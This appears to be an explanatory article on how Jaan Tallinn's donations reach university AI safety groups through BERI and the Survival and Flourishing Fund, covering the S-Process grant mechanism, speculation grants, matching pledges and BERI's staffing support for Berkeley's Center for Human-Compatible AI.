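# Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and BERI as funders of university AI safety groups

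## The donor, the charity and the fund

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped to build Skype. Since the 2010s he has paid for research on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Much of this research concerns artificial intelligence, and some of it is done by university groups at Berkeley, Cambridge, Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere. Two organisations have handled much of the money for these groups. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that hires people and buys things for university groups. It is named after the city and is legally separate from the University of California. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects applications and advises Tallinn and a few other donors on whom to fund and how much to give.

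### Tallinn's money and its purpose

Tallinn was a founding engineer of the file-sharing program Kazaa and then of Skype, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile *Jaan Tallinn*. The profile also names him as a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which both work on existential risk. He made his first fortune from software and a larger one from investing. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* describes him as an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, investments that are in tension with the purpose of his giving. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, approached Tallinn early in 2021 while seeking investors. The company has since made Tallinn a billionaire, according to the headline of Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic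 сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026).

Tallinn has stated that purpose several times. When a reader of *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* asked about past grants for longevity research, he replied that he had always ranked human life extension below "civilisation's life extension". In a May 2024 comment under *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2024) wrote that the top priority should be to slow down "the extinction race", and that success would leave time for more deliberate measures. In December 2026 he called for a moratorium on training further AI models in a BBC interview, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026). University research is slow, so a donor with these priorities has reason to treat it as one option among several, and the grants follow this pattern. Not every gift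 has concerned extinction. Fortune (2020) reported a donation to a technology company that Tallinn had earlier backed, for work on algorithmic bias, opaque systems and data privacy.

The scale of Tallinn's giving is easier to establish than that of most private donors, because he publicly committed to a yearly minimum for 2020 to 2024, in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, and then reported against it. The minimum was 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. Only "endpoint grants" counted towards it, meaning roughly money that reaches an organisation which will spend it and not pass it on.

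In 2020, the first year of his pledge, Tallinn gave $4.3 million, about twice the minimum, mostly through SFF's rounds. The price of ether then rose. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, he reported $22 million in grants for that year against a commitment of $14.4 million, and conceded that up to $1.9 million of this had gone to organisations that make their own grants. In 2023 he gave $44 million against a commitment of $23.8 million. For 2024, the last year of the pledge, he reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* $51 million in grants, against a minimum of $42 million, and another $2.0 million for administration and for software used in philanthropy.

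He has kept giving without a pledge. In the first quarter of 2025 he granted more than $4 million and promised at least $10 million to that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round. SFF's list of awards is the best guide to his giving in 2026. The fund expects its main round that year to distribute $63.64 million, compared with its earlier forecast of $14 million to $28 million. The money also comes from a second large donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The listed awards add up to about $25 million from Tallinn outright, about $29 million from Moskovitz, and about $9 million in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from others.

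### BERI as a grant-maker, 2017 to 2019

Andrew Critch, a mathematician with a doctorate from Berkeley who went on to do AI safety research there, co-founded BERI and incorporated it in February 2017. BERI was meant to give researchers on existential risk the administrators, technical help and expert advice that universities were slow to supply. In March Critch asked the Long-Term Future Fund, a small pool of donations for work of this kind, for $50,000. The fund's manager explained in its *March 2017* (2017) that a non-profit independent of any university could serve several groups at once and move faster than a university office. The manager also knew Critch and trusted him to make it work. The fund gave BERI all the money it had, $14,838, and other donors made up the rest.

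In July 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy funded BERI as a service charity, granting it $403,890 for its core staff and their work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at UC Berkeley. Within months BERI was also making grants. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the start of its grants programme to September 2017, when it gave $100,000 each to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent research group in Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute. In December Tallinn donated about $5 million to the programme, more than twelve times the Open Philanthropy grant, and BERI, then less than a year old, became a distributor of his money.

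Little of the money BERI gave away that winter went to universities. The largest grant that Rice records, $800,000 in January 2018, went to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation co-founded by Critch, towards a permanent venue. Another grant of $100,000 paid for a new version of LessWrong, the discussion site where Tallinn later posted his yearly accounts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, got $20,000 for a conference on AI, ethics and society and $5,000 for a symposium. In January 2018 BERI also set up the BERI Support Fund, a separate body meant to add oversight to its grant-making, though Rice's entry on the fund includes the query "how?".

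In its first years BERI helped professors with tasks such as hiring a programmer, which required a payroll, patience and a good relationship with the professor. It also chose which of many organisations deserved $800,000. Applicants had to be able to accept its judgement as fair, which was harder when BERI worked alongside some of them every day.

### The 2019 hand-over

BERI announced in the summer of 2019 that it would stop making grants to charities from Tallinn's donations. Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, copied the notice to a discussion forum on 27 August. Teams separate from BERI would take over these grants, and Critch would oversee the change and probably go on advising Tallinn. BERI kept only its small grants to individuals, which were part of its work with particular groups.

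The main successor was SFF, which Critch established with Tallinn's support. Its starting money, about $2 million, came from BERI's programme of grants to organisations, which Tallinn had funded. In the last quarter of 2019, SFF opened a round with between $1 million and $2million to give. It would fund only charities, so anyone without one had to found one, join one or find one willing to sponsor them.

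SFF calls itself a "virtual" fund, and mostly does not hold the money it helps to allocate. It runs the application process, appoints evaluators, and turns their judgements into amounts using a procedure called the S-Process. The donors then pay. In the second round of 2020, SFF was still one of three funders, alongside Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, according to its *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. By 2026 the list of awards named only Tallinn and Moskovitz as sources.

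BERI also looked for more professors to work with, and posted its own call for new partners on the EA Forum in May 2020. Sawyer Bernath took over as its head that year, and Critch is now its president, a volunteer post. Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 to help BERI start new collaborations, in which BERI hires, buys or organises for a university group that remains part of its university. The group gets these services free, so BERI has to raise the money elsewhere. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI had received over $7 million from Tallinn, over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $1.6 million through SFF and about $5 million from others. Tallinn and SFF together supplied about half of the total.

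The hand-over separated choosing recipients from spending money on their behalf. It also meant that BERI applied for Tallinn's grants instead of distributing them. In 2026 SFF recommended $549,000 in general support for BERI itself, with $221,000 from Tallinn and $328,000 from Moskovitz.

### Two routes to a university group

What happens to an award after SFF recommends it depends on whether it is legally a gift or a sponsored grant. A gift is money for which the donor gets nothing specific in return, though the donor may say which group or subject it is for. A sponsored grant pays for a defined project with a budget, an end date and reports, and a university office signs the agreement and checks the spending against it. Almost all SFF awards are for "general support", which lets the recipient decide how to spend the money, so they resemble gifts. One of Tallinn's largest grants of 2023,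 $1 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was listed as a "gift to the Tegmark research group at MIT".

BERI is a public charity, which in US law means a tax-exempt organisation that has a reasonably broad base of support or a public function such as teaching. A private foundation, by contrast, usually gets its money from one family or company. American donors can deduct what they give to BERI. Public charities can house donor-advised funds, in which a donor pays into an account at the charity, takes the tax deduction immediately and gives up ownership of the money. The donor then advises the charity on where the money should go. The charity makes the final decision, though it seldom refuses. SFF has such an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

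The receiving charity is the legal body that takes in a grant, and it may not be the group the donor wants to fund. A laboratory is usually not a legal entity, so another organization must hold its bank account. For a university group, that organization is usually the university or BERI.

Suppose that SFF recommends $100,000 for a professor at Berkeley who wants a programmer for a year. By the direct route, the money goes to the Regents of the University of California, which is the university's legal entity, or to a foundation that raises funds for the university. The university credits the professor's group with the money, less any overhead, the share that an institution keeps for its general costs. The professor decides what the money is for, but the university spends it under its own rules. To hire the programmer, the professor asks the university to create a post. University staff grade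 it, advertise it and set the pay within the university's scales, and the programmer becomes a university employee.

Under the BERI arrangement, the same $100,000 goes to BERI, which sets it aside for that group. The professor tells BERI who is needed. BERI hires and pays the programmer, who works with the professor's students every day but is not on the university's staff. If the professor prefers computing time or a workshop, BERI pays for that instead. The university never holds the money, and its purchasing and hiring offices do not control how it is spent. The professor has as much say as before, but BERI is now legally responsible for making sure the money is spent properly.

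Some groups have used both. The choice depends on how the university treats gifts and how quickly it can hire, not on the donor's purpose.

### Reading SFF's table

The main public record of this is a long table on SFF's website. Each row gives the round, funding source, organisation, amount, receiving charity and purpose. These six rows from the 2026 round omit the purpose column because every entry in it is some form of general support.

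| Round | Source | Organisation | Amount | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF-2026 | Tallinn | UC Berkeley, HealthcareAI | $297,000 | The Regents of the University of California |
| SFF-2026 | Tallinn and Moskovitz | Cornell University, LIL Lab | $433,000 and $27,000 | Cornell University |
| SFF-2026 | Tallinn | Stanford University, Lean Verification for Safe AI | $35,000 + $40,000‡ | Stanford University |
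| SFF-2026 | Tallinn and Moskovitz | University of Chicago, Existential Risk Laboratory | $19,000 and $310,000 | BERI |
| SFF-2026 | Tallinn | BERI-CLTC Collaboration | $57,000 | BERI |
| SFF-2026 | Tallinn and Moskovitz | BERI | $221,000 and $328,000 | BERI |

The receiving charity shows whether an award went directly to a university or through BERI. Berkeley, Cornell and Stanford received their awards directly, while the Chicago laboratory and CLTC, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley, received theirs through BERI. Money for Berkeley groups therefore took both routes in a single round. Where a row has two amounts, they follow the order of the donors' names, and the double dagger marks a matching pledge. The last row is general support for BERI itself. It may pay for staff who serve many groups, and readers cannot trace it from the table to any one of them.

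The column sometimes names BERI for projects that SFF does not list under a university. In 2026 these included GreenEarth and the Conflict Superintelligence Institute, for which BERI was the receiving charity. Acting as the legal home for a project that has none is called fiscal sponsorship, and charities usually charge a percentage for it. Many of SFF's other recipients also depend on fiscal sponsorship, and a project's legal home can change. According to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, received its 2024 award through the charity Rethink Priorities. In 2026 it received its award in its own name.

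Universities are a small part of what the fund supports. SFF lists roughly $63 million for 2026, counting matching pledges. Universities were the receiving charity for about $1.05 million of that and BERI for about $3.8 million, but much of BERI's share was for projects outside any university or for BERI itself.

These figures need some caution because the rows list recommended grants, not confirmed payments. In its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) warns that some awards may never become grants if they prove too difficult or slow for Tallinn to complete, that others may appear later, and that the sponsor or purpose may change. SFF also notes above the table that the latest recommendations may be missing. Published rows do change, as with a 2026 award to a research network called AFFINE. SFF has published two versions with the same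 amounts, one naming the Beacon Institute for Global Catastrophic Risk as the receiving charity and the other naming Principles of Intelligence.

A larger gap is the money that never passes through SFF. Most of Tallinn's giving in 2020 went through SFF's rounds, but a year later he wrote of a substantial charitable project outside that year's figures and said the S-Process alone could not handle such an amount. The $4 million he gave in early 2025 was separate from his promise to that year's SFF round. A university group missing from the table may therefore still have received Tallinn's money, and a group in the table may have received less than the listed sum, or received it later. Only the university's or BERI's accounts can show what a group received.

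## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund sets the size of a grant

SFF sets grant amounts using the S-Process, where the S stands for "simulation". In each round, several recommenders estimate how much good another dollar would do at each applicant, and the donor estimates how much to trust each recommender. Software then simulates allocating the money, $1,000 at a time, and the donor sees the result before committing to it.

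### From application to allocation

SFF and the donor choose the recommenders together. For the second round of 2021, Tallinn sought varied views and a mix of new and experienced recommenders, and made part of the selection at random. Panels change considerably from year to year. In 2024, SFF's named recommenders included the blogger Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Neither was among the nine it named in 2025, when another three stayed anonymous.

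The recommenders read the applications and declare conflicts of interest, which bar them from funding the applicants concerned. Each recommender then draws a curve for every applicant that seems worth evaluating. The curve shows the marginal value of money, which is how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant has already received. In 2021 a recommender set the curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and how sharply the curve bends between those points. The software has since allowed other shapes, as long as the curve never rises. Only the ratios between a recommender's own values matter, so recommenders can't gain influence by doubling all their values. In 2021 they could also put a value on holding money back for a later round.

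Over several meetings, the recommenders read each other's notes, argue and revise their curves. The software highlights the applicants they disagree about most. The curves become final at the end of the last meeting.

The donor draws the same kind of curve for each recommender. In the simulation, the donor's next $1,000 goes to the recommender the donor values most at that point, and the recommender gives it to the applicant for whom they value the next dollar most. The software then moves one step down both curves and repeats until the money runs out.

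According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn could adjust the final amounts in 2025, and donors can always make grants that the process did not endorse. In conversation with Chen (*Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*), Oliver Habryka, who helped design the S-Process, defended letting the donor decide last. A recommender might mark down a good applicant in the hope that colleagues will fund it, and a donor who decides last can look for such tactics. The donor can also see what an extra million dollars would fund before deciding whether to give it.

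### Two laboratories and $300,000

Suppose that a recommender called Ruth has $300,000 to direct and two applicants to consider. She gives the first dollar to Lab X a value of 10, falling evenly to 0 at $400,000. The first dollar to Lab Y has a value of 5 and the curve reaches 0 at $200,000. If x and y are the dollars that each laboratory has received, the next dollar is worth

- 10 − x/40,000 at Lab X
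- 5 − y/40,000 at Lab Y

The first $200,000 all goes to Lab X, because until then its next dollar is worth more than 5, the value of Lab Y's first dollar. The two labs are then level, so the remaining $100,000 alternates between them, and Lab X ends with $250,000 and Lab Y with $50,000. The next dollar would be worth 3.75 at either lab, so Ruth could not do better by moving money from one to the other.

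In the same example, Omar sees no value in funding Lab X. He gives Lab Y's first dollar a value of 8, falling to 0 at $400,000. He and Ruth take turns allocating $1,000 at a time until their money runs out.

| Money each recommender directs | Lab X receives | Lab Y receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth $300,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Ruth $300,000, Omar $100,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Ruth $150,000, Omar $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

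When Omar has $100,000 of his own, he gives it all to Lab Y. Lab Y then has more than Ruth would have given it, so she gives her whole $300,000 to Lab X. Each lab gets $50,000 more than when Ruth was the only one giving, including Lab X, which Omar thinks is worthless. If the donor instead divides the original $300,000 equally between them, Ruth gives her half to Lab X and Omar gives his to Lab Y. Lab X then gets $100,000 less than when Ruth allocated all the money, even though her opinion of it hasn't changed.

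SFF's published amounts follow the same pattern. In 2025 an AI safety group at the University of Toronto received a recommendation of $101,000, which combined $48,000, $36,000 and $17,000 from three sets of recommenders. The total depended on the recommenders' curves and the money available, so nobody had to decide that $101,000 was the right sum for the group.

Amounts also vary between rounds, because a new panel, a donor's changed opinion of a recommender or stronger competing applicants can alter an award even if nothing has changed at the laboratory. BERI's collaboration with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley received $141,000 in 2025 and $57,000 in 2026, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Funding for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rose from $548,000 to $2.2 million, about $1.4 million of it conditional on raising money elsewhere. A professor who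 hires based on one award has little reason to expect the same amount the next year.

### One enthusiast is enough

Omar could fund Lab Y even if Ruth objected. SFF designed the S-Process this way to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited to fund over applicants that everybody finds acceptable. A panel that voted would tend to reject unusual research, which a private donor is often best placed to support.

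Individual recommenders can argue against a grant during the round or warn the donor about it, but they cannot veto it. In 2025, SFF recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, although at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation.

University groups have benefited from the support of only a few recommenders. The three recommenders on the Fairness Track, a panel looking for uses of AI that help people with little power, directed all $141,000 that went to BERI's cybersecurity collaboration. The other nine recommenders directed nothing to it. Some of them may have liked it but left it to colleagues with fewer good alternatives, so the source of an award doesn't reliably show who approved of the applicant.

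To offset the influence of individual enthusiasm, SFF has added a simulated panel member called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves average everyone else's, weighting each person equally. An applicant that several people like moderately may do well on this average even if it is nobody's next choice. FAR AI, a research non-profit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 recommendation in 2025 this way. But this simulated member directed only $3.58 million that year, about a tenth of the total, so enthusiasm still counted for much more than consensus.

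### Mowshowitz's account

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI, was a recommender in the second round of 2021, which distributed $9.6 million, and he published a long account of it soon afterwards. The work involved four meetings of several hours each, private discussions, calls with applicants and many hours of reading. He thought this was a lot of time, but still far too little for the amount of money involved. Later in the round, the recommenders focused on decisions that might still change the allocation. This was a sensible use of limited time, but it meant they judged some applicants on little more than a first impression.

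Mowshowitz also thought the process rewarded applicants for asking for too much. By default, the software assumed that the value of each further dollar fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the most the applicant could use. A laboratory that could use exactly $100,000 therefore appeared to have almost no use for its last few thousand. If it made a case for $1 million instead, a further dollar at $500,000 still appeared half as useful as the first. In the example above, if Lab Y persuades Ruth that it could use $400,000 instead of $200,000, and she leaves its starting value at 5, its award rises from $50,000 to about $67,000 and Lab X loses the difference. Recommenders could bend the curves to correct for this, but he did not think they corrected enough.

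Mowshowitz's advice to applicants was deliberately cynical. He told them to apply even with poor prospects, ask for a lot, tell a familiar story about their impact, and get to know insiders without creating an obvious conflict of interest. Recommenders had little time and often knew the same people, so a vague doubt about someone's competence could seriously hurt an application. SFF has no formal connection with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with it. Mowshowitz said he disagreed deeply with that movement. His criticism is more persuasive because he also praised the other recommenders for cooperating honestly. Even capable people acting in good faith had favoured applicants they knew or could easily categorise.

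These habits disadvantage an unknown professor more when money is scarce. In 2021 it was plentiful. Mowshowitz thought that any one recommender, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it, so an applicant mainly had to convince someone that funding the applicant was better than doing nothing. He served on the panel again in 2024 and 2025.

SFF later made several changes that bear on his complaints. It added the Fairness Track and a Freedom Track, the latter meant to find ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and so brought in recommenders with other interests. For 2026 it also announced rounds on subjects that earlier panels may have neglected. It has become stricter about deadlines too. In *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, the call for Mowshowitz's round, SFF welcomed late submissions but didn't promise that anyone would read them. In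 2026, a late application had to wait for the next round.

Recommenders are still short of time. In 2026 they had to skim every application that had passed the first stage, but did not have to evaluate each one fully. Habryka thinks even this is too much work and would let recommenders specialise in fields they understand. He was planning a competing fund when he said this, and his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, is among SFF's larger recipients, so he knows the process well and has an interest in how it changes.

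### Speculation grants

Applicants first need a speculation grant, a smaller and faster award from one of about 40 people whom SFF calls Speculators. The Speculators' combined budgets were about $20 million in February 2025, up from $4 million when the program began, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. Tallinn provided all of the money. One Speculator can approve a grant alone, in principle within a week of the request.

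An applicant needs a speculation grant to be sure of a place in the main evaluation, though a recommender can occasionally add an application directly. SFF reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure covers only evaluated applications, so it is not the share of all applicants who get one.

SFF subtracts any speculation grant a lab has already received from its later award. If Lab Y had received a $30,000 speculation grant before Ruth's round, and she recommended $50,000, it would receive another $20,000. If the speculation grant had been $60,000, Lab Y would keep it all and receive nothing more. A lab therefore cannot lose money by taking a speculation grant, though a poor evaluation afterwards may hurt its reputation.

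That evaluation also affects how much speculators can recommend later. SFF gives the example of Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant. The recommenders in the next round judge that the grant did as much good as $33,000 would have done if every dollar were as valuable as the round's best. Tallinn has decided to replenish budgets by three times this amount, so Alice gets $99,000 added to the $150,000 left in her budget. She can now recommend up to $249,000 in grants, though she never receives any of the money herself.

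The arrangement encourages Speculators to back applicants that the next panel will like, even though they don't know who will be on it. This probably improves their judgement, but it also lets the panel's tastes influence which applicants reach it. A Speculator can still spend her budget on something the recommenders will dislike, but she will then have less to spend next time.

SFF can restrict Speculators as well. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 it stopped all speculation grants to advocacy organisations, after about 25 of them had been led to expect such grants. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million in funding. Most university laboratories would not count as advocacy organisations, but the episode shows the risk, for any group, of counting on a speculation grant before it arrives.

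### Matching pledges and the Initiative Committee

Since 2025, applicants have been able to take some or all of an award as a matching pledge. They choose a deadline and a rate, from 25 cents to $4 of Tallinn's money for every dollar they raise elsewhere. If Lab X took $100,000 of its award as a pledge at $2 per dollar raised, it would have to raise $50,000 from other donors to receive the full amount.

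SFF wants to bring in more donors and make recipients less dependent on its own. It also rewards applicants for accepting the risk, using software that raises their evaluations to reflect the outside money a pledge might attract. A low matching rate requires much more fundraising. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, chose 25 cents on the dollar in 2025 and would have to raise almost $2.8 million to claim its full $696,000. The Toronto group chose a dollar-for-dollar match for $51,000 of its $101,000. It had already been awarded $30,000 as a speculation grant, so only $20,000 of the recommendation was both new and unconditional.

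In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) set up its Initiative Committee, which chooses grant recipients without asking for proposals. In *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the fund advises anyone with a proposal to use the ordinary application process, so a professor can do little to reach the committee beyond being known to it.

### Themed rounds and the 2026 main round

SFF also runs S-Process rounds on single subjects. One in 2024 distributed $4.1 million for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are features built into AI chips that would let others verify or limit how the chips are used. In 2026 SFF opened rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with $2 million to $4 million and its own recommenders. AI researchers may apply if their work fits, but each application can enter only one of the three rounds.

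The main round was much larger. SFF planned to distribute $10 million to $20 million through the Main Track, with six recommenders, and $2 million to $4 million through each of the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, with three recommenders each. Its announcement named Tallinn as the only donor. Moskovitz has since joined as a donor, which explains most of the gap between this plan and the $63.64 million SFF now expects to distribute. Tallinn's part, about $34 million with matching pledges, is still more than SFF had planned to distribute in total, and is close to the $34.33 million it recommended in 2025.

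When a round has several donors, they can trust the recommenders to different degrees, and the estimated value of giving a laboratory more money falls as it receives money from any of them. The donors' shares can be very unequal, so an applicant with two backers may in practice depend on one. Dovetail, a research group, received $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz, while METR's whole award came from Tallinn.

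SFF did not foresee Moskovitz's money, but its forecasts have been low for years. It has distributed at least as much as it estimated in every main round since 2019, and more than it estimated in every one since late 2022. In 2025 the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million against a planned maximum of $4 million, while the Fairness Track's directed $1.8 million, slightly less than planned. Because donors decide last, they can give more when they like what they see, so a published budget is a poor guide to how much a laboratory might get.

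### What a professor submits, and when the money comes

A professor applies through SFF's rolling application, an online form that also serves as the application for a speculation grant. An older form, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, required a second application for that. The paperwork is still heavy. Habryka complained in 2026 of having to give the same answers in several places, and Chen, who applied that year on behalf of the funding platform Manifund, called the application the most complicated he had ever seen.

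Several laboratories at one university may apply separately, as long as each has its own plan for impact. The receiving charity can be in any country that the United States does not consider an adversary. The themed rounds require a supplementary form. By default, recipients must publish their results openly and release their software under permissive licences. A professor whose university hopes to license the work commercially should raise this before applying.

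Applications for the 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and Speculators had until 6 May to approve grants that would count for that round. SFF planned to announce its recommendations in September and distribute the money before the end of the year. A laboratory that applied at the deadline could wait eight months for the main award. Most speculation grants arrive within a month of approval, so a professor who wanted to hire someone for the autumn could plan only around the smaller speculation grant.

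## UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

BERI first turned grant money into staff, equipment and events for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2017, two years before SFF existed. Donors have since funded CHAI's work both directly and through BERI, once in the same month. Their choices suggest what they thought each route was good for.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, directs CHAI. The center opened in August 2016 with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Its researchers study how people can keep control of AI systems, including systems more capable than they are. Engineers usually give an AI system a fixed objective, such as keeping people on a website for as long as possible, and the system pursues it even when the results are harmful. Russell (2022)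 set out an alternative in *CHAI Progress Report*, in which the machine's objective is to help people get the future they prefer. The machine is uncertain what they prefer and treats their behaviour as evidence. It therefore has a reason to let people switch it off, because someone who reaches for the switch probably knows of a harm the machine has missed.

By April 2022, CHAI had nine faculty investigators, about 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, 18 affiliates and five staff. In its first year, students did some of the practical work. Smitha Milli, for example, built and maintained the centre's website.

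### BERI's argument for outside help

In its first year, CHAI had enough money but lacked people who could do small jobs at short notice. BERI based its 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy on this need. As a small charity, BERI could try out several contractors before committing to one, make decisions quickly and pay for almost anything that would help a researcher. It offered to typeset papers, draw illustrations, resolve conflicts between software packages and find better desks.

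Open Philanthropy recommended the sum BERI asked for, but not a further $245,810 that BERI said it could use. It had the impression that universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support. Neither BERI nor Open Philanthropy offered a comparison of how long the same appointment would take at a university and at BERI. The claim rested on experience, but BERI was only a few months old and had little experience yet.

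CHAI held its first workshop on Friday and Saturday, 5 and 6 May 2017. The centre had arranged the event at short notice and partly outside office hours, when university staff could not help, so BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston. Gianna Kone, Russell's administrator at the university, wrote that Heston "was able to be there when nobody else could be". Kone hoped for a lasting arrangement with an organisation that knew Berkeley's people and policies. An outsider who had to learn these for every event would have been much less useful.

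BERI also lent CHAI a professional web developer while the centre tried to hire one through the university. Milli, who was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, wrote that anyone at CHAI could now email the developer requests, which he usually handled the same day. This was much faster than she had managed herself and left her more time to study AI safety.

BERI chose both witnesses for a funding application, so praise is expected, but their details are specific enough to be useful. Nobody from the university was free on the day of the workshop. CHAI could hire its own web developer, but this was taking longer. In both cases BERI was faster at something Berkeley could in principle have done itself.

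The proposal also contained a more interesting argument about careers. Young academics advance by publishing. Turning their code into a package others can use, or checking that they can reproduce another laboratory's result, takes time and may not add to their publications. An engineer who wants a job in industry can show the same package to an employer. This is a good reason for a laboratory to have engineers, but a weaker reason to employ them through BERI, because universities can employ engineers too. The case for BERI still depended on Berkeley's slow hiring.

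### How BERI hired for a group

If a CHAI student in 2017 had no time to tidy up code that other laboratories wanted to use, the student or a professor could ask BERI for help and discuss whether BERI could provide it. BERI's executive director then vetted the request with advice from others, considering how much good the job would do and how easily somebody else could do it. The second question mattered because a charity that pays for what a university would have done anyway does little more than save the university money.

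If the director approved, BERI looked for an engineer and tried them out on a small project, typically for two months. It budgeted for several trials per role because it expected some candidates to be unsuitable. Those who proved capable, reliable and communicative could then get a longer contract. BERI used these trials before large projects that needed a lot of preparation, so an urgent job like the workshop did not have to wait.

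From then on the researchers directed the engineer, sometimes very informally. The web developer, for example, took his instructions by email from whoever at CHAI needed something. BERI's operations manager handled payroll and legal compliance, and BERI paid for the work with money it had raised.

BERI needed this money in advance. When it applied to Open Philanthropy, it had about $50,000 available, including a $5,000 loan, which was not enough to promise anyone a year's work. About three-fifths of the grant was for contractors at CHAI. BERI intended to move money between roles as needs changed, so it could pay for a programmer if CHAI needed one more than an illustrator.

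BERI was less well prepared to vet requests. Its director, a volunteer with a full-time research job, hoped to spend at most one day a week on it, and BERI wanted to pay a part-time deputy to share the work.

BERI still hires for professors in much the same way. In April 2026 it advertised for an assistant in the Princeton laboratory of Jaime Fernández Fisac, a former member of CHAI. The assistant would work remotely, starting at 10 hours a week, for $35 to $50 an hour. A full year at those hours would pay $18,200 to $26,000.

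### Engineers, computers and interns

Open Philanthropy made five grants to BERI for its work with CHAI, worth $2,985,050 in all.

| Date | Amount | Main purposes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | BERI's core staff and contractors for CHAI |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | Machine learning researchers for one year and support for CHAI for two |
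| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster, other computing resources and a part-time system administrator |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 | Interns' stipends, software and computing for two years |

The first role on BERI's 2017 list for CHAI was a machine learning engineer, who would release the centre's software, reproduce published results and measure how well different algorithms worked. Open Philanthropy paid for more such engineers in 2019, after conversations with professors and students persuaded it that the engineers could help CHAI make more progress. Some of those professors and students presumably stood to benefit, but they were also well placed to know what was slowing the research.

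In November 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 for BERI and $200,000 for the university to support CHAI. CHAI planned to spend the smaller grant on research by graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, pays for grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.

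This division makes sense because a doctoral student has to belong to a university, and a postdoctoral researcher normally does, but an engineer can work beside them while on another organisation's payroll. Open Philanthropy was using BERI to supplement what it gave the university.

The largest of the five grants was mainly for equipment. Good Ventures records that BERI would help to create a computing cluster, a set of linked computers for CHAI's researchers to run experiments on. This was a longer commitment than those BERI had described in 2017, such as hiring contractors who could be let go after a two-month trial, because a cluster has to be housed, maintained and repaired for years to be useful. The grant paid for a part-time administrator to help with this.

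Open Philanthropy then supported CHAI's interns. The centre usually took about seven a year, according to *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, an evaluation by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. Some were students, and others had technical jobs and wanted to move into AI safety. With seven interns a year, the $500,000 would come to about $36,000 each, including software and computing.

Repeated grants are better evidence than testimonials, because Open Philanthropy could have stopped paying. It may also have seen information that the public has not, since BERI planned to record the requests it received, the hours its contractors worked and how satisfied researchers were, and to share these records with funders in confidence. However, Open Philanthropy had paid for CHAI's launch and wanted the centre to succeed. Its grants show that it thought BERI was a good way to help CHAI, but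 not how much better BERI was than the university at the same jobs.

Other donors also supported BERI's collaboration with CHAI. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* included funding for it, but Tallinn co-founded that institute, so its decision is weaker evidence of independent agreement than Open Philanthropy's.

### Who wrote the software

It is harder to find out what BERI's engineers produced. The most likely example is *imitation*, a free software library for training machines on human examples and judgements. Some of its seven algorithms copy what a person does, while others use demonstrations, or comparisons between two attempts at a task, to estimate what the person wants.

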